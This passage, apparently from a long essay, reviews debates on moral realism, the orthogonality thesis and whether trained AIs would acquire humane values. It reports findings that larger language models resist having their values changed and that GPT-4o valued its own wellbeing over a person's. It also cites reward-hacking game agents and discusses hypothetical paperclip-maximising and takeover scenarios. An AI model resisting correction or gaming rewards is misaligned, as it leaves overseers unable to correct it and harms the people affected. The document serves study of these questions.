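Forethought therefore argues against expecting most powerful people to converge on the correct moral view and act on it, even in fairly good conditions. If there are no independent moral truths, the view each person reaches depends on their starting point and how they choose to reflect. Correcting factual errors and contradictions would not be enough to make their views agree. Two people who both became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Each of these questions is another free parameter, like the one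 Soares found in general intelligence.

Humans might still converge on moral beliefs to some extent, because we start with similar bodies, feelings and needs. On a view like Street's, that would be no reason to expect the same beliefs from aliens, or from AIs whose training hadn't given them a similar starting point.

Capable reasoners are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs if moral realism is true, though those beliefs might not move them to act. Forethought also expects that the correct moral view would strike most people as very weird, even alien. If moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, realists can't promise that people will like it. A strange view isn't necessarily inhumane, since a medieval judge would have found a ban on torture strange. Universal benevolence, if it is true, would protect the weak better than any of the bargains between powerful agents. But it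 might also imply that parents have no special reason to favour their own children, and that love and beauty matter only for the wellbeing they bring.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is more likely to come from some people finding the right values and bargaining with everyone else than from everyone converging on those values. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be. That estimate includes the effect of such bargains, so it isn't the probability that people will converge.

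### Whether AI models' values become more alike

Language models let researchers look for convergence among reasoners that did not evolve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 models using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed the models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured whichever came first.

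They then looked for utilities that would reproduce each model's choices. They treated the utility of an outcome *x* as varying around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

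Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) among a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. More capable models also had more similar utilities. The researchers compared the models' lists of utilities by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are in exact proportion and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, across different families of models.

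Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this result comes from shared training data. The models learned from much of the same text, and larger ones may have absorbed its opinions more fully. Their developers also fine-tune them in broadly similar ways. Similar training could therefore explain the result even if capable reasoners don't tend to find the moral truth.

Some of the rise might come from the measurement, because weaker models answer less consistently and random answers hide similarities. Suppose two models' real preferences have a correlation of 0.8. If only half of the variation in each model's measured utilities reflects its real preferences, the measured correlation will be 0.4. If 95% does, it will be 0.76, even though the real preferences are the same in both cases.

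Some of the values found are poor candidates for moral truth. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More encouragingly, larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force. They were also more opposed to having their values changed later, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation would suggest. All of these are stated preferences, from models that are well over a year old. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

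The similarity is also a problem for Dale and Saad's parliament, whose members are supposed to be vulnerable to different arguments. Models that learned from the same text may share weaknesses even if developers tell them to take different sides.

To distinguish moral discovery from the effect of shared training text, researchers could train several series of models, from small to large, each on texts with a different moral outlook. One series might be trained only on writing from societies that accepted slavery. If its larger models rejected slavery more firmly than its smaller ones, and more firmly than the dissenters in their training text could explain, that would be real evidence for Huemer's account. If the larger models in each series instead moved closer to the views most common in their own texts, shared training text would better explain why today's models agree.

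## Would knowing what is right change what an agent wants?

Suppose a machine that wants only to make paperclips has studied moral philosophy and correctly concluded that suffering is bad. It has to choose between two mines. The first would supply metal for 1,000 tonnes of paperclips but poison a village's well and make 50 people ill. The second would supply metal for 900 tonnes and harm nobody. The machine foresees all of this and correctly believes that opening the first mine would be wrong.

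Reasoning might never lead a machine to the moral truth, and there may be no such truth. But even a machine that has found it won't spare the village unless its belief about what is right affects what it does.

### Moral judgement without moral motivation

David Hume argued that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who learns that a fence is electrified will keep away from it only if they don't want a shock. If Hume was right, the paperclip-maker could come to believe that suffering is bad and still open the first mine. Its utility function counts only tonnes of paperclips, and no belief would make it count illness as well.

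Many philosophers, called motivational internalists, think that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. They would doubt the sincerity of someone who said that eating meat is wrong and then ate a steak without the slightest reluctance. Externalists think that a person can mean the judgement and not care. On their view, learning what is right usually moves people because most people have a separate desire to do what is right, much as medical advice moves people who want to be healthy.

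The two sides disagree about the amoralist, someone who can tell right from wrong as reliably as anyone, and may even teach ethics, but feels no pull toward doing right. Externalists think such a person could make real moral judgements, while internalists think the judgements must lack something. A paperclip-maker that opened the first mine without hesitation would be an extreme amoralist.

Internalism, moral realism and Hume's view are hard to hold together. Realists usually treat moral judgements as beliefs. If they are, and beliefs alone don't motivate, as Hume held, then moral judgements alone don't motivate, which internalists deny. So a realist who hopes that moral knowledge alone will restrain the machine has to reject Hume's view, at least for moral beliefs.

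Rejecting it may still not save the village, because internalism implies only that a moral belief provides some motivation. Suppose the machine's moral belief makes it treat each illness as equivalent to losing *w* tonnes of paperclips. The first mine is then worth 1,000 − 50*w* and the second 900, so the machine chooses the second only if *w* is above 2. If *w* is 1, the machine opens the first mine, although the belief motivates it enough that it would have chosen the second if that mine had yielded 960 tonnes.

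### The argument from realism and internalism

In 2018, Olle Häggström described how moral truth might make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, moral. If objective moral truths exist and reasoners can discover them, a superintelligence would know them. It would also be motivated to follow them if internalism is true, meaning that anyone who recognizes a moral truth is motivated to act on it.

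These premises are fairly popular, as Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned toward moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If answers to the two questions were independent, about 27% would be both realists and internalists. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

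Dung argues that even if the strongest form of internalism is true, it doesn't predict what an intelligent agent will do, because it is only a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a professor of ethics has no wish to behave well, an internalist concludes that he isn't really judging that he ought to, perhaps because he uses "ought" only for what other people call obligatory. The internalist doesn't predict that he will reform. Likewise, if the paperclip-maker says that suffering is bad and then opens the first mine and makes the villagers ill, internalism implies only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement.

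This is a good reply to the argument as it stands. Intelligence makes it likely that a machine can work out which acts are right, as the professor can. But internalism applies to moral judgement in a fuller sense, which includes being motivated to act on it, and the argument doesn't show that intelligence leads a machine to judge in that sense. A realist could instead claim that anything which clearly understands suffering will start wanting to prevent it. Dung's reply doesn't refute this, but the claim is about how minds work and needs its own evidence.

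Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and the machine may be neither.

Bostrom argued earlier that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. A strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh any motivation that comes from moral beliefs, as it does when *w* is 1. A machine might also be highly intelligent without having those motivating beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire, though it still steers toward paperclips. Bostrom adds that even if anyone who fully understood the moral facts had to act on them, a machine could be superb at planning but lack some faculty needed for full understanding.

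These defences protect only the claim that a machine could be both brilliant and immoral. If moral beliefs could motivate by themselves, machines without an overriding desire for something else would tend to act on them, and intelligence would lead at least some machines to better goals.

### Whether intelligence brings morality with it

A looser argument appeals to experience. Dung reports an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few of the great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. Dung adds that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the German population. Their intelligence seems to have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism.

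The history is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the scientists who left, including Albert Einstein, were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the regime was driving Jewish academics out of their posts. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. The scientists who did oppose Hitler on moral grounds could reason from ordinary human sympathies, which the paperclip-maker lacks.

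The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that intelligence and moral sensitivity might develop together, because learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally important features of a situation may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, developers who build a highly intelligent machine will normally give it moral sensitivity too, and couldn't easily remove it without damaging the rest of the machine's intelligence.

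*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes a similar argument against Armstrong's claim that intelligence constrains final goals extremely little. It argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so if there are moral truths, they will tend to have true moral beliefs. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. One commenter objected that "likely" doesn't follow from a series of tendencies. Suppose that intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with true moral beliefs, which have a correlation of 0.5 with good goals. If intelligence affects goals only through moral beliefs, its correlation with good goals is just 0.25 in a simple linear model.

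Dung objects to the step from beliefs to goals. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world but need not care about their conclusions. The paperclip-maker would normally refuse to adopt a more moral goal, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill.

People do change their final goals after reflecting on them, so Dung has to explain why machines would be different. He suggests that human final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because people also want friendship and justice for their own sake and can change their minds about them.

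Dung's other suggestion, that developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, is better. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles forever, and getting better at the game didn't make them stop. The CoinRun agents also became skilful without acquiring the goal their trainers intended, although they show that the reward doesn't determine the goal quite as directly as Dung implies. Dung leaves open whether training on any reward at all could produce the far wider abilities of a superintelligence. If it couldn't, intelligence would constrain goals to some extent.

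### What a fully rational machine would want

A bolder argument is that the paperclip-maker keeps its goal only because it hasn't reasoned far enough. Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays seems irrational, however well he plans. If he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a pain is, and would start to care about pain on Tuesdays too. In the same way, on this argument, a machine vastly more intelligent than any person would see that suffering is worth preventing and that paperclips aren't worth making for their own sake.

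People who argue this way can agree that a brilliant paperclip-maker is imaginable without expecting one to exist. We can also imagine a machine that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it thinks is a myth, but nobody expects to meet one, because the abilities that make it good at other subjects would also work on biology. To take over the world, the paperclip-maker would need a lot of mathematics, which it couldn't learn by observation alone. It would be odd if the reasoning it used to learn mathematics failed only when it turned to ethics. Human beings offer some support for this view, since evolution shaped us to reproduce, yet we have learned to reject some of the instincts it gave us.

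But the comparison with evolution fails because Parfit's man has no false beliefs. He knows that Tuesdays are like other days and that the pain will hurt him just as much, but he has no desire to avoid pain on a future Tuesday. "Rational" can mean being good at weighing evidence, staying consistent and choosing means, and he may be excellent at all three. It can also have a wider meaning that includes wanting what is worth wanting. A machine that was fully rational in the wider sense would spare the village, but a superintelligence might be rational only in the narrower one.

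A realist can reply that reasoning does more than make beliefs consistent, and can show us directly that some things aren't worth pursuing. That may be true, but the paperclip-maker already believes that suffering is bad and that opening the first mine is wrong. The realist still has to explain why seeing this more clearly would give the paperclip-maker a new desire.

### Korsgaard's argument from agency

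The philosopher Christine Korsgaard tried to answer this question by starting from what it takes to act at all. In her 1992 Tanner Lectures on Human Values, she imagines a lawyer whose dead client left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. The lawyer could secretly suppress it. She would disapprove of herself for doing so, but she has read Hume and thinks this feeling exists because unjust acts usually do harm. Since this one would do only good, she sees no reason to heed the feeling.

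The lawyer's moral feelings now influence her less because she understands where they come from. But Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should stop there. The lawyer can also ask whether doing good is a reason to act, and then ask the same about any other motive.

Korsgaard thinks every reflective agent has to decide whether its desires are reasons to act. An animal simply acts on its desires, but a person can step back and question them. Following Kant, Korsgaard argues that to decide whether a desire is a reason, a person has to ask whether they could accept acting on it as a law for themselves. At this stage, almost any law will do. It might be to follow whatever desire they have at the moment, to serve their own interests over their whole life, or to follow the moral law, which is to act only in ways that all rational beings could agree on.

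The law an agent adopts depends on her "practical identity", the description under which she values herself, such as mother, doctor or citizen. Korsgaard argues that no human being can value herself only as a maker of paperclips. We need a practical identity because we are reflective beings who can't act without reasons. Someone who sees this can ask whether it matters what such beings do, and if she answered no, she would have no reason to do anything. So anyone who acts has to value her own humanity, by which Korsgaard means this reflective nature.

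Valuing your own humanity doesn't yet protect anyone else. Korsgaard concedes that consistency only forces you to admit that other people's desires are reasons for them. To show that they are also reasons for you, she turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language only they could understand, and argues that reasons can't be private either. This last step is doubtful, because the paperclip-maker can understand why the villagers want clean water without sharing their reason for wanting it.

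Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects to the whole approach. He compares agency to chess. You aren't playing chess unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent, and this aim makes some moves correct. But if the building is about to collapse, you have no good reason to go on playing, and so no good reason to make the correct move. Similarly, even if every agent must value humanity, you can still ask why you should be an agent. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is very much like an agent but lacks whatever feature brings the moral commitments.

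In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) defends Korsgaard's approach. He agrees that agents can ask whether to remain agents, and says we do so whenever we consider taking a nap or a general anaesthetic, but that we answer by an agent's standards. In his view, something outside agency can't ask what it has reason to do, because that question makes sense only from an agent's point of view. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent.

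Both replies concern whether morality has authority over agents. The villagers need to know what the machine will do, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a shmagent can ask for reasons. Even if real agency requires questioning one's desires, someone could build a machine that never questions its desire for paperclips. Like Korsgaard's animals, it would act directly on what it wants, but it would plan far better than they do. It could poison the villagers' well even if Korsgaard wouldn't count it as an agent.

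### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that a machine unable to question its goals could threaten humanity. They say the usual argument that AI might cause human extinction has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and people couldn't control it, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means a general ability like ours, only greater, while in the second it means skill at reaching whatever goal an agent has. Both premises may be true, but they don't support the conclusion if "intelligence" means something different in each.

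Müller and Cannon imagine a program whose goal is to win at Go. As long as it considers only moves on the board, it is harmless. To become dangerous, it has to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They ask why a program that can look beyond the board couldn't also realise that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think any line between these two kinds of thought is arbitrary.

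Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program can consider all of these thoughts without concluding that they are true. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means "helpful for winning at Go", then nothing is more important than winning. If it means "good for people's welfare", the program can agree that some things are more important and keep trying to win, because it doesn't care about people's welfare.

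Häggström expects that a superintelligence will be able to reflect on its final goals and will sometimes do so. But he expects it to change them rarely, except under pressure from other agents, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has.

Müller and Cannon are right that the two senses differ, and that a program able to look beyond the board could think about its own goals. But the danger comes from its ability to make plans involving banks, power supplies and people, and it can use this ability for any goal. Müller and Cannon consider the reply that an AI might see what is right without wanting to do it. They answer partly by asking whether an AI with no motivation at all would be dangerous, but the paperclip-maker has plenty of motivation and lacks only a reason of its own to care about suffering.

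Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, and a realist might deny this. His reasoning would fail if there were moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical that it holds, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it. The last condition is stronger than ordinary internalism, which would let the machine feel some reluctance and still pursue its goal.

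### An agent that already wants to do what is right

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-making machine couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. It would have wanted something more like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

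Moral knowledge makes the difference that realists hope for when a machine already wants to do whatever is right. Suppose a second machine has this goal, and makes paperclips only because it believes that doing so is right. When it learns that suffering is bad and that opening the first mine would be wrong, it opens the second mine instead. It drops a mistaken instrumental goal but keeps its final goal. For this machine, the moral question belongs to P in the formula for expected utility, which represents its beliefs, and evidence and argument can correct those. Even Hume could accept this, since the machine wanted to do right from the start.

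Someone has to give the machine the desire to do what is right, but training might easily produce a different one. A machine with that desire will behave just like one that wants to do what its trainers call right, as long as the trainers make no moral mistakes. If they make mistakes, training favours the desire to do what they call right. For example, if the trainers think that the villagers' health doesn't matter, they will mark down a machine that gives up 100 tonnes of paperclips to protect it.

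Developers who managed to make a machine want to do right would also have to accept the consequences of what it discovered about morality. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered whether pleasure is all that matters morally. A superintelligence that acted on this view would have strong reason to turn as much matter as it could, including the matter in human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure. As a compromise, Bostrom proposed keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals and converting the rest of the accessible universe. But people would have to build that exception into the machine's goal, since a machine that wanted only to do what is right would have no reason to make it.

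Armstrong suggested to Häggström that an AI's goal is like a point that moves as the AI reflects and stops when it reaches a goal the AI would keep. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could stop at nearly any goal. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, it always stops at the goal that morality prescribes. It may also be able to stop at only a limited number of goals, some much better than others, in which case an AI's final goal would depend on the goal its developers first gave it.

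## Are humane values what such pressures tend to produce?

The only agents known to have humane values got them from natural selection acting on one line of apes. Yudkowsky and Soares read this history as a warning. They conclude that rewarding an agent for one thing doesn't determine what it will want, because selection favoured only the spread of genes but produced creatures that want love and music. They also think selection could have produced many things other than kindness. Other writers find this history reassuring or think it has no bearing on AI.

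### What selection rewarded and what people want

Selection favours genes that leave more copies than their rivals. Biologists measure an organism's success by its inclusive fitness, which counts its own offspring plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, with closer relatives counting for more. If people had fitness as their final goal, they would want everything else only as a means to it.

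People don't generally make it their goal to spread their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *A lot of people want kids*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that sperm banks have to pay their donors. People who wanted to spread their genes would pay the banks. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, making the child immune to disease without changing its personality. They expect most parents would eventually welcome it, although it would end their genetic line.

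Soares gives another test in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that better serves its evolutionary function, such as getting you to settle where food is plentiful, and to make up for any loss of attractiveness to mates. An agent that wanted only fitness would accept at once, but Soares would refuse. A commenter added that evolutionary psychologists rejected the fitness-maximising picture in the late 1980s. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced it with a set of separate adaptations, for tasks such as finding food or caring for kin, that correlated with fitness in ancestral conditions.

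Soares thinks this much should be uncontroversial. People disagree about whether it carries over from humans to AI. If an AI came to care about friendliness the way people care about their genes, he and Yudkowsky expect it to invent something that does to friendliness what contraception did to reproduction. The AI would be satisfied with a pointless imitation of the friendliness people had meant.

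### Is evolution a fair comparison for training?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and AI training are too different to support this step. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good conduct doesn't. Evolution selects genes, which build a brain that learns for a lifetime and loses nearly everything it has learned when it dies. Pope calculates that even a brain that updates itself only twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the gene pool once. Developers can adjust an AI's network directly at every step, so they can influence much more of what it learns.

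Pope also denies that modern people are ancestral people in a new environment. A woman born in 1990 learned what to want in a world that already had sweets and contraceptives. Pope would compare her and her ancestors to two networks trained separately on different data, not to a single trained agent that went wrong in new surroundings, as the CoinRun agents did.

Carlsmith also points out that selection couldn't have aimed human desires directly at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept, whereas language models learn early from human writing what honesty and helpfulness mean. This makes it more likely that their motives will form around those concepts. But he acknowledges that knowing what honesty is doesn't guarantee wanting to be honest.

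Pope concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases. The objection is fair, but evolution supports only a modest conclusion. It shows that a process can reward one thing for a very long time and still produce minds that want something else, but not how often this happens when the people running the process can watch for it and change the rewards.

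Pope's answer also depends on how developers behave. He thinks no sane developer would leave a learner unsupervised while it did billions of times more learning than its overseers supplied. Byrnes expects people to build AIs that make long chains of discoveries by themselves. If Byrnes is right, developers would recreate part of the gap that made human desires so hard for natural selection to control.

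### Are humans a success by the measure of fitness?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that, contrary to the usual account, evolution succeeded in aligning humans with reproductive success. He holds that only the final outcome matters, and estimates that by this measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out, and we don't.

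Katja Grace similarly writes in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* that humanity is plausibly doing "astonishingly well" by natural selection's goals. She allows that a species obsessed with its own survival would probably do better, and that people are still at great risk of foolishly wiping themselves out.

Cannell's critics reply that selection favours a gene that increases its share of the population, even if the population shrinks as a result. Suppose that members of a species leave an average of 1.1 surviving offspring each, counting one parent per child. A new gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but as it spreads it reduces the number of offspring everyone leaves. Because carriers always have the advantage, the gene spreads to the whole species. By then the average has fallen to 0.84, so the species shrinks by 16% a generation. Cannell answers that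 selection among groups and species can limit such genes. His critics think this is much weaker than selection within a species.

Even if Cannell is right about the score, it measures results rather than what people want. Parents who love their children may have many descendants without caring about genes. A reader of Grace's essay made the related point that selecting for fitness didn't produce agents that robustly pursue it, so a change of environment can break the connection between what they want and fitness.

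Selection may eventually correct this. In many rich countries, couples have too few children to replace themselves, and selection would favor a strong wish for a large family if children inherited it. If 1% of people had this wish, always passed it on, and left 1.5 times as many descendants per generation as everyone else, they would be a majority after 12 generations. That would take about 300 years, whereas contraceptive pills spread around the world in a few decades.

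Natural selection was therefore a form of feedback on humans' final goals, since it changed what our ancestors wanted as well as what they did. But it favoured whatever desires went with fitness at the time, and it corrects outdated ones very slowly. Faster correction wouldn't obviously have made people more humane. Someone who devotes years to a stranger's orphaned child often reduces their own fitness, so if goals were corrected as quickly as beliefs about floods, some of the kindest human desires might have disappeared long ago.

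### How other social animals cooperate

If kindness is a likely result of selection for cooperation, other social species should show something like it. In 1964, William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping relatives. A gene for helping tends to spread if *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two animals are related, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Giving up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more satisfies the rule, because ½ × 3 is greater than 1. For an unrelated stranger, *r* is 0, so the rule is never satisfied.

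Ant colonies are families, and their workers cooperate more closely than people do. In 2018, Erik Frank and colleagues described how Matabele ants, which raid termite nests, carry injured nestmates home and lick their wounds. About 80% of injured ants died within a day without this treatment, and about 10% died with it. But the ants left the most badly injured behind, and they don't need to feel for one another to behave this way. They also help only nestmates, and ants of most species attack members of other colonies.

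A species organised like this might even have a conscience. Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". These women would have a strong sense of right and wrong, but their values wouldn't be humane.

Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives, and their lines separated only one or two million years ago. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) compiled five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, including inferred and suspected ones, and one suspected killing by bonobos. Most of the chimpanzee killings were attacks on other communities. But chimpanzees can be kind to members of their own group. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, Christophe Boesch and colleagues (2010)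 recorded 18 adoptions of orphans. About half the adopters were male, and only one of them was the orphan's father.

Bonobos are friendlier to outsiders than chimpanzees are. In experiments by Jingzhi Tan and Brian Hare (2013), bonobos chose to share food with a stranger before sharing with a member of their own group, but they wouldn't give up their own food if they couldn't meet the stranger. One explanation for why the two species differ is that bonobos had a more reliable food supply, so females could stay together and resist aggressive males. If so, a fairly small difference in circumstances led two very similar apes to treat strangers differently.

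Some form of helpfulness has also evolved in animals only distantly related to us. Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern (2020) trained African grey parrots to exchange tokens for food, then gave one bird the tokens and let only its neighbour make exchanges. The grey parrots passed tokens to their neighbours, though blue-headed macaws in the same experiment mostly didn't. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, so parrots and humans probably didn't inherit this behaviour from a common ancestor.

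These cases suggest that evolution fairly often produces help for relatives, companions and partners, but less often produces concern for weak outsiders. They are limited evidence about AI, because adults in all these species feed or protect their young. Sympathy may have begun as parental care and spread from there, in which case its evolution in these species would be a poor guide to minds that have neither parents nor young.

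### Was human kindness an accident?

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares considers the more hopeful view that a young mind surrounded by other agents gets better results by treating them well, and may come to care about them for their own sake. Ruthless people haven't taken over the population, perhaps for the reasons Frank gave, and an AI trained among people might learn to care in much the same way.

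He thinks such pressures probably wouldn't produce humane values. Kindness helped our ancestors win trust, but an agent could instead win it by building a record of honesty, making its thoughts easy to inspect, or merging with its allies. Even an agent that takes on some of its partners' goals has to settle how many to adopt, how long to stay patient, and which forms of cheating to punish. Human kindness includes particular answers to these questions, and a mind that answered them differently might turn on its partners when no human would.

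Empathy may also depend on how human brains work. Soares finds it plausible that we imagine other people's minds with much of the same machinery we use for our own, which would explain why the thought of someone else's pain can hurt. An AI might represent people in a completely different way from how it represents itself. It could then predict their pain accurately without any pain-like reaction of its own.

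Soares's last argument concerns reflection. Suppose an AI cares about people only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices that it doesn't care about people it can't see, it could resolve the inconsistency by extending its concern to everyone or by dropping the concern altogether. People have faced a similar choice about distant strangers, and some have extended their concern. Soares sees no reason to expect an AI to do the same by default, and thinks small differences in how it handles such conflicts could have large effects.

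These arguments show that kindness might not have developed, but they don't show that it is rare. Human kindness survives large differences in upbringing and experience. For example, people born blind never see a smile or a tear, yet they don't seem to care any less about others. Someone who studied humans 100,000 years ago could have predicted that their descendants would still feel empathy and love their children, even if nobody could have predicted contraceptive pills.

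The same observer could have predicted that people would still want revenge. Boudry and Friederich describe seeking dominance and accumulating resources as typical drives of evolved creatures. So if parts of human nature recur elsewhere, some of the worse parts may well recur too.

Soares describes an AI built from nothing by its own incentives. That description fits present systems poorly, because they can pick up groups of related traits from human writing, but any kindness they learn that way still comes from the same lineage of apes.

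### What happens if one value is missing?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that an AI that acquired most human values but not all of them could be nearly as bad as one that acquired none. He imagined a mind with almost every human value but no dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. He claimed that more than one such omission could ruin the future by itself, though not that every omission would.

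If an AI's goals omit one good, how much value is lost depends on how different goods combine. Suppose a good future has ten features, such as joy, freedom and variety, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of surviving in an AI's goals. The chance that all ten survive is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

| How value depends on the features | Average share of full value |
|---|---|
| Each feature adds a tenth | 90% |
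| Three are essential and the other seven add up | 66% |
| All ten are essential | 35% |

The chances might not be independent either. If an AI learns all ten features from the same texts, the features may succeed or fail together. With a 0.9 chance that all ten survive and a 0.1 chance that none does, the average is 90% in every row.

It also matters whether a value is missing or only too weak. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between happiness and novelty, and the value of the result is the product of the two amounts. An even split gives the maximum, 50 × 50 = 2,500. An AI that doesn't care about novelty spends nothing on it and gets 100 × 0 = 0. One that cares too little about novelty, and splits its resources 90 to 10, still gets 900, or 36% of the maximum. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the book's website, distinguishes an AI that has only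 some humanlike values from one that has all of them at a low weight.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from the same Forethought series as their essay on convergence, that a future's value is more like the product of several factors than their sum. They think a single serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds, could lose most of a future's potential value. If value equals a single factor that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, it has a 50% chance of exceeding half the maximum. The chance is about 15% if value is the product of two such independent factors, and about 3% if it is the product of three.

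I think they make a good case that the best futures are a small target, but they measure value as a share of the best achievable future. A future with 5% of that value might still be far better than the present, if the best is good enough. Their argument supports Yudkowsky's claim that small differences in values can lose much of what was achievable, but it doesn't show that every near miss would leave a world its inhabitants found empty or miserable.

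Yudkowsky now puts less weight on cases where an AI's values almost match human ones. Carlsmith quotes him as explaining that the 2025 book "does not go very hard" on fragility because current techniques are too crude to get that close. Yudkowsky expects an AI to learn some parts of human values roughly right for its training cases, then to prefer something very far from what its makers hoped for once it has more options. He and Soares also say that engineers who could instil everything except a love of novelty could almost certainly keep the AI from acting until they had finished.

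### Would a little kindness be enough?

Paul Christiano has defended a much weaker hope, which doesn't require an AI to share most human values. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, he finds it plausible that AIs will be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals. A superintelligence might control so many resources that looking after humanity would take only a tiny fraction of them. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that cared about us a billionth as much as about everything else might leave us enough to live on.

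Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that an AI wouldn't necessarily help humans just because helping would take a tiny share of its resources. He compared the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, then one of the richest people in the world. That came to about $77, which Arnault wouldn't give to a stranger just because he could easily afford to. This answers the claim that wealth alone makes agents generous, but Christiano's hope depends on the AI having at least a slight preference for helping. Similarly, many horses survived after cars replaced them for transport because some people liked them.

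Competition wouldn't quickly remove a preference this small. If the slower of the two growing populations described earlier had used only a millionth of its growth for what it valued, it would still have made up 49.99% of the total after 5,000 periods. But keeping people alive may require a minimum amount of resources. If rival AIs heated the oceans in a race to build factories, people would need enormous shelters, and an AI willing to use only a millionth of its resources to protect them might not be able to build those shelters.

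Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up even a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". They also argue that if it did, the preference could take many forms that people would hate. The AI might grant every wish, and so destroy humanity the first time somebody wished for that. It might enforce the moral opinions of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Its other preferences could also interfere. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might still change them for reasons of its own, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive.

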